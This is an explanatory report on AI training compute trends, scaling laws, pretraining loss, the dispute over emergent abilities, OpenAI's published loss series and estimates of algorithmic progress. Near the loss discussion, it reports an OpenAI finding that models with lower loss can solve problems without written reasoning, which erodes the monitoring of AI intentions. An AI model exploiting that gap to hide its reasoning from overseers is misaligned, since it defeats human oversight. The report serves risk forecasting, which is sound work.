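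The formula based on parameters and tokens gives nearly the same answers. Nesov assumes that the network uses about an eighth of its parameters on any one token. His old guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion in all, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement shows only that his assumptions are consistent with one another, not that they are right, since he chose the new ones to fit what McCandlish had said.

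Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that Opus 5.0 might be too. He expects Mythos and Fable to be above that, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. To work out what the disclosure implies, he supposes Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also cut his forecast for Anthropic's next very large run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format to 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit.

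| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 0.2 | Epoch AI, from remarks on cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | 3 | 0.5 | Epoch AI's list |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | 1.3 | Epoch AI, from hardware and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 series | 7.3 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Nesov's revised guess |
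| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | 14 | 1.2 | Nesov's supposition |
| Anthropic's delayed run | 1.5 × 10^27 | 71 | 1.9 | Nesov's forecast |

If these figures are roughly right, no known model had completed a second tenfold step beyond GPT-4 by December 2026.

The low totals may also leave out some of the compute used to make the models. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI each keep pretraining a single base model and release several versions along the way. He also thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos. If so, a rival building Opus 4.8 from scratch might need far more compute than Anthropic's total for it.

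### Chips, power, money and data

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If it had kept growing at that rate after GPT-4, the largest run would have reached nearly 9 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about a seventeenth of that. A company may have done a larger run in secret, but outside estimates for 2026 are also far below the trend.

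OpenAI's older practice of multiplying compute by 100 with each new GPT would be even harder to sustain. Releasing a new generation every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic when he spoke to Transformer. Releasing one every three years would require almost fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks for manufacturers in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit), rather than the processors themselves.

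A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. But if a developer's compute grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year. Starting from 12 percent, it would need nearly all the world's AI chips after three years. A developer could also use a larger share of its own chips for a single training run, which would leave fewer for experiments and paying users.

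A company can also increase training compute by training for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without their contribution, fivefold yearly growth would fall to about threefold. Runs may stop getting longer because a company that starts a very long one commits itself to the chips and methods it has at the start, and a competitor who starts a year later with better ones may finish first.

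Data center size also limits training runs, because spreading a run over several sites is less efficient. In 2025, according to Transformer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be the only data center big enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. This constraint has loosened quickly. By December 2025, the Microsoft data center that Lee described could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. A company with access to such a site has to decide whether a run that large is worth more than other uses of the chips.

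Power becomes a serious obstacle at larger scales. An H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment but not the cooling, so the 200,000 chips in the example above need 300 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would take about 32 million H100s for three months and nearly 50 gigawatts, about the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. Rubin chips perform about four times as many 8-bit operations for the same power, which would reduce this to around 12 gigawatts, still a huge amount for one project. Epoch AI lowered the investment figures in two of its 2025 scenarios because the original figures implied unreasonably high power demand in 2030.

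In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projections, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by 2030. It costs $30 billion in the cautious scenario, where progress is disappointing, and $1 trillion in the aggressive one, where investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Investors' confidence alone could therefore change the size of the largest run by a factor of about 30.

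Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. But most of Anthropic's new models in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so rising compute spending is weak evidence that training runs are getting larger.

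Data may be the hardest limit to estimate. If developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, a run with 10,000 times the compute needs 100 times the text. At Nesov's revised ratio of 60 tokens per active parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 1,400 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Developers can repeat their data a few times, add images and video, or have models write new text. They can also train a larger model on less data than would otherwise be ideal, though the model then costs more to run. Post-training also faces a shortage of tasks that a model can practise on and a program can check.

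### How many steps the limits allow by 2030

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that chips, power, data and the delays inside large clusters would permit a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The estimate doesn't address whether a company would choose to train at that scale. For a more current comparison, the table below starts from Nesov's forecast of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the run delayed until January 2027 and applies different growth rates for four years. You also expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

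| Assumption | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | Tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of what is feasible | 2 × 10^29 | 4.0 |
| Growth of 2.5-fold a year, like new chip capacity | 6 × 10^28 | 3.4 |
| Threefold a year, the trend without longer runs | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.8 |
| Fivefold a year, the full trend since 2020 | 9 × 10^29 | 4.6 |

The fivefold row is doubtful because it exceeds what Epoch AI thought feasible and because the largest known runs have already fallen behind that trend. Growth in line with chip supply is easier to defend and still gives more than three tenfold steps, but only if companies choose to make such runs. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Anthropic's disclosure makes the lower part of that range more plausible.

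Each step will probably take longer after 2030. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, investment in the largest training run grows by only 20 percent a year from then on, as power and chip production become harder to expand. At that rate, spending takes almost 13 years to rise tenfold, so a fifth or sixth step in raw compute would depend mainly on cheaper and more efficient chips.

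## What a tenfold increase does to training loss, and what loss says about dangerous abilities

If developers make three or four more tenfold increases in scale by 2030, the effect on pretraining loss will probably be easy to predict, but even someone who knows the loss exactly will find it much harder to predict the effect on any particular dangerous ability.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. To calculate it, a tester finds the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a passage, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each a probability of one sixth has a loss of 1.79. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy or log-perplexity.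 Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.79 is a perplexity of 6, as if the model were guessing among six equally likely tokens.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss with a short formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because writers make choices that nobody can predict. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β the extra loss from limited text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The exponents α and β determine how quickly it shrinks as N and D grow.

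To find the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

They also concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens about equally. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind tested its own advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher, on over four times as much text with the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test.

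With ten times the compute, N and D each grow by a factor of 3.16. Raising 3.16 to the power of 0.34 gives 1.48, so the term for model size falls by 32 percent. Raising it to the power of 0.28 gives 1.38, so the term for data falls by 28 percent. Together, these reductions cut the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI corrected the constants after recovering much of the original data from a figure in DeepMind's paper. The published formula fitted that data poorly, and its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37), a tenfold step removes about 34 percent of the reducible loss.

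The table applies both versions to a hypothetical model with GPT-4's estimated compute and 20 training tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's recommendation. The model would have about 410 billion parameters and train on about 8.2 trillion tokens.

| Tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 | Reducible loss, 2022 constants | Total loss, 2022 constants | Reducible loss, corrected | Total loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
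| 0 | 0.145 | 1.84 | 0.084 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.103 | 1.79 | 0.055 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 1.76 | 0.037 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 1.73 | 0.016 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.82 |

The correction barely changes the effect of one step, but it nearly halves the reducible loss left at GPT-4's scale. Both columns extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The constants are also specific to DeepMind's text, tokens and training methods. Another company's loss can be higher or lower because it is measured on different text. Code, for example, is usually easier to predict than prose.

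### How a small fall in loss can matter

The first tenfold increase in compute beyond GPT-4 reduces the total loss in the table by only about 2 percent with the 2022 constants. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 16.0 to 16.6 percent.

But these small gains multiply over a long text. A drop in loss of 0.042 per token adds up to 42 over a 1,000-token passage, so the larger model gives the whole passage a probability about e^42, or 10^18, times as high.

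The average also includes both easy and hard tokens. Most are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or the closing bracket in a line of code. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by working out a difficult chemical or mathematical step, and that a new model raises the probability of getting it right from 1 percent to 90 percent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which is about a tenth of the fall from the first tenfold step. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the loss alone which improvement occurred.

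### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models didn't improve sharply until about 10^23 FLOP. On a broad set of exam questions, models up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models of 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

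This pattern was alarming for anyone worried about catastrophe, because safety tests on one model could find no sign of an ability that the next would have in full.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. If a correct answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. A score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer therefore makes steady progress look abrupt.

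They tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with scale. Testing the models on more questions showed that even the small ones did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

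Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on several tasks the loss improved in small models even while the task score stayed near chance. The two papers therefore agree about much of the data but disagree about whether the all-or-nothing score is a distortion.

In the case of catastrophic abilities it often isn't one. A program that almost exploits a flaw gives an attacker nothing, and a weapon made with one wrong step may not work at all. Consider a hypothetical attack with 50 steps, all of which have to succeed, and an error rate that halves with each new model:

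| Error rate per step | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |

If testers let the first model try 20 times, there is a 73 percent chance that they see no success, even though halving its error rate per step twice would let it succeed about a third of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest measuring the error rate of each step, which would let testers see the danger coming. But testers would have to know the steps, and real models detect some of their mistakes and try again, which complicates the calculation.

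Du, Zeng and colleagues found evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that scoring methods do not fully explain sudden gains in ability. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and compared them by loss instead of compute. On some tasks, including school mathematics problems and exam questions, models of every size stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained even with a score that changes smoothly. Within one family of models, loss can therefore be a better guide to ability than size or compute. But they identified the threshold only after training the models, and the 2.2 figure applies only to their text and the way they split it into tokens.

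### Forecasts of task performance

Several groups have tried to predict task scores before training a large model, with mixed results.

OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast was accurate for most groups of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the hardest tasks, which small models almost never complete, matter most for forecasts of danger. OpenAI also reported a surprising result on the Hindsight Neglect task, where a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

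*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3.1-405B's score on a multiple-choice science test. Meta first used training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into a score using a curve fitted to earlier models. The forecast covered about four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. This is impressive, but it was only one test, and earlier models already did fairly well on it, which gave Meta the data to fit the curve from loss to score.

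*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024, Epoch AI) tested forecasts of benchmark scores using models from eleven architectures that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to predict the larger models' scores. For a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. If his method predicted that a model with ten times the compute would succeed at a task 30 percent of the time, a true rate of 12 or 48 percent would not be unusual.

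A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on any one of them, because sudden gains on some tasks offset disappointing results on others. A dangerous ability, such as being able to help make a known pathogen, is more like a single task than an average, so it is harder to predict.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, but the model's choice also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. A model can raise its probability for the right answer from 20 to 30 percent and still choose wrongly if its most likely wrong answer rises from 25 to 35 percent.

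Better methods extend the forecasts a little. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on examples of the task. This made the ability appear in weaker models, and they used the size of the shift to predict where it would appear without the extra training. At best, they could predict this from models with a quarter of the compute that the ability requires, which is a warning of 0.6 tenfold steps. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier results and found that task performance followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases.

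### OpenAI's loss series

Most of this research used models far smaller than those of 2026, because the leading developers kept their loss secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures along with a proposal for shared limits on development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most training techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Loss also gives a single scale for comparing models of different generations, while a benchmark is informative for only some of them. Pachocki points out that today's tests would reveal almost nothing about GPT-2, and that models from around GPT-4's time had nearly perfect scores on the tests of GPT-2's day.

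The models all predicted the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The values below are from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report that reproduces the whole series. Models listed together have the same value.

| Date | Model | Loss | OpenAI's label on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Improves by thinking before it answers |
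| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
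| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 | |

The loss fell by only 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 0.127, five times as much, in the next 11 months. GPT-4.5, released during the first period, had a loss of 0.876. This was lower than GPT-5's, as one would expect from GPT-4.5's larger training compute, and OpenAI did not release a model with a lower loss until a year after GPT-4.5.

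OpenAI's models improved greatly at programming, mathematics and other work during that period, so equal loss does not mean equal ability. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

Pachocki nevertheless sees a connection between low loss and new abilities. In an internal OpenAI test where models attempt unsolved mathematical problems, breakthroughs came one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The Millennium Prize problem on the chart is probably the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model, working as about 10,000 agents, had solved a version with a smooth external force. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining methods could advance in a similar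 burst as early as 2027.

He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. This range corresponds to a perplexity of almost exactly 2, meaning the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half. The unreleased model's loss needs to fall by another 0.032 to reach 0.70, which is less than the difference in loss between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

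### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the lines meet in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Only a handful of models came after the break, so the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

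Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would have an internal model in Pachocki's range by February or March 2027 if the faster rate continued. At the older rate, it would take at least another year and a half.

One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI's Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing, and only part to automation, although he says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. 日本時事新聞 adds that, in a separate OpenAI report, the pretraining team credited humans with every important idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, and a few said that it had supplied an important insight.

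In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the break needs no special explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used computing capacity it already had. gw criticised METR for omitting this explanation from its report. This explanation fits Pachocki's and the flat stretch well, and it implies that the loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.048 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one.

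Anthropic's loss is a partial check. According to METR, it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was flat. This too suggests that OpenAI was catching up. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the levels aren't comparable.

Two general measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example when they reason before answering. Benchmarks usually don't limit how much a model writes, so progress in this skill can raise scores while the loss barely changes. Such progress could have raised OpenAI's scores from 2023 to 2025, with lower loss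 contributing a larger share of the gains in 2026. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. If it is right, a steep fall in loss need not mean that dangerous abilities are arriving any faster.

### Whether the shape of the curve is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out code is small.

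The same post raises the concern that a new tokenizer may have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so putting more text into each token makes each one harder to predict. If GPT-4o's tokens held 5 percent more code, for example, its loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 in GPT-4's tokens, and much of the flat stretch would become steady progress. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. An uncorrected change could explain why the curve looks flat after GPT-4. The tokenizer could explain the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed it again, to one that puts less text into each token.

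Ord also pointed out that OpenAI measured the loss on code, while developers have been training recent models on more and more code. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's codebase without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against this. He measured the loss of 19 reasoning models with published parameters on code, web text and miscellaneous data written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for their different tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result was nearly the same whichever kind he used. But he could not run OpenAI's models, whose training data may have shifted further toward code.

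The possible artefacts cast more doubt on the exact size of the break than on its existence. When a company's loss on the same code, with the same tokenizer, falls from 0.888 to 0.761 between models released eleven months apart, its pretraining has improved a great deal.

### Could anyone have predicted the abilities?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, responded to the chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is the most important objection to using loss as a measure of danger, and the record mostly supports it.

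OpenAI labeled its chart after it knew what each model could do. Nobody is known to have said in 2023 that a model would become a cybersecurity expert at a loss of about 0.83 on OpenAI's code, or that mathematical breakthroughs would start at about 0.76. Du and colleagues also found their threshold of 2.2 by studying models that already existed. Pachocki did make his prediction of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he didn't name an ability, so it is hard to see what result would prove it wrong.

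The successful forecasts, such as OpenAI's for HumanEval and Meta's for science questions, were for tests that smaller models could already partly pass. Testers could forecast a dangerous ability in the same way if they could break it into steps and measure weaker models on each one. They can do this for some threats, at least roughly. The method won't help predict an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

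Loss is still useful despite this objection. Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Ivanov's data, loss and release date together account for 90 percent of the variation in general ability, though at a fixed loss the models still improved over time, about half as fast as the best models with published parameters. A new low in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, even if nobody can predict what the tests will find.

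OpenAI has also tied one safety-relevant ability directly to loss. In a study from November 2026, it found that models with lower loss can solve more problems without first writing out their reasoning, 日本時事新聞 reports. Developers watch for bad intentions partly by reading that reasoning. OpenAI cautions that loss is an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects this kind of monitoring to become harder as pretraining improves.

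### From loss back to tenfold steps

Converting Pachocki's range into tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 requires E, the loss that would remain on OpenAI's code even with unlimited compute. OpenAI hasn't published E, so the table uses several possible values. It also assumes that each tenfold step, using GPT-4's methods, would remove 30 percent of the reducible loss, as in DeepMind's original formula.

| Assumed value of E on OpenAI's code | Tenfold steps from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) | Tenfold steps from GPT-4 to the middle of Pachocki's range (0.69) |
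|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The first row is a lower bound, because no model could predict code perfectly. E must also be below 0.68, or no model could reach the lower end of Pachocki's range. Within these limits, GPT-4 could be anywhere from about one to well over three tenfold steps away from the range, and a different exponent for code would widen that spread.

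These steps are measured in effective compute relative to GPT-4's methods, so the raw compute totals could be far lower. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the fall in loss OpenAI got from more compute and how much from better methods.

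## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A developer can build a better model by using more training compute or by getting more out of the same amount. Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the methods of March 2023 would have needed five times as much compute to produce an equally good model, the gain is 5. Because the two factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a well-known 2024 forecast on such a sum.

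Most writers call the efficiency gain algorithmic progress, although it usually includes gains from better training data as well.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure efficiency gains by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same loss or benchmark score. AI companies can do this fairly directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From a curve of performance against compute for its 2025 methods, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

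Outsiders don't have those curves, so they work from models whose compute and scores are public. Some draw a line through the models that, over the years, needed the least compute to reach a given score. Others fit a statistical formula to a large collection of models.

The best-known estimate comes from such a formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on three standard bodies of text. They started from DeepMind's scaling law and replaced its parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

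N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is the reference year. The constants α′ and β′ are the rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and each token. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add. If both kinds of efficiency doubled every 16 months, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, from about 90 versions of its scaling formula, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023, while raw compute grew about a millionfold.

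Ho and colleagues were wary of that total because no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also incorrectly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

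### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most later estimates based on published models are higher. They cover newer models and usually score them on benchmarks, so they include some gains from post-training that don't appear in the loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of four- to eightfold a year, depending on which family of Llama models it uses to judge how much raw compute helps. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ryan Greenblatt guessed 4.5-fold in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold.

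Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. For each of several ability levels, Scher fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic in the discussion under the paper took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. Scher doesn't rely on the method alone and expects a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

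Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply match an ability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because latecomers know the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

Researchers who trained models themselves found slower progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated progress of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured 1.57-fold a year for 2019 to 2025. Both groups used very small models, and neither counted gains from reinforcement learning.

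### How far a compute requirement falls

Suppose that a dangerous ability would have needed 10^27 FLOP of training compute with the methods of March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. That is 48 times GPT-4's estimated compute, or 1.7 orders of magnitude more. If the requirement halves every eight months, it has halved 5.6 times in the 45 months to December 2026 and is 49 times smaller. The same ability now needs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as GPT-4.

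| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate | Total gain in 45 months | Compute needed in December 2026 (FLOP) | Tenfold steps from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 5 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 0.9 above |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 16 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 0.5 above |
| 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues | 49 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0 |
| 4.5-fold | Redwood Research | 280 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 0.8 below |
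| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 5,600 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2.1 below |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 76,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.2 below |

The choice of rate for algorithmic progress changes the answer by a factor of about 10,000, as much as the increase in raw compute that Epoch AI thought feasible between GPT-4 and 2030.

The bottom two rows imply that a developer could reach an ability nobody has reached yet with less compute than GPT-3 used, which is hard to believe. A catch-up rate doesn't apply here, because no one had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2023 and so there was no stronger model to learn from. A more direct check is to compare GPT-3 with OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Epoch AI derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison.

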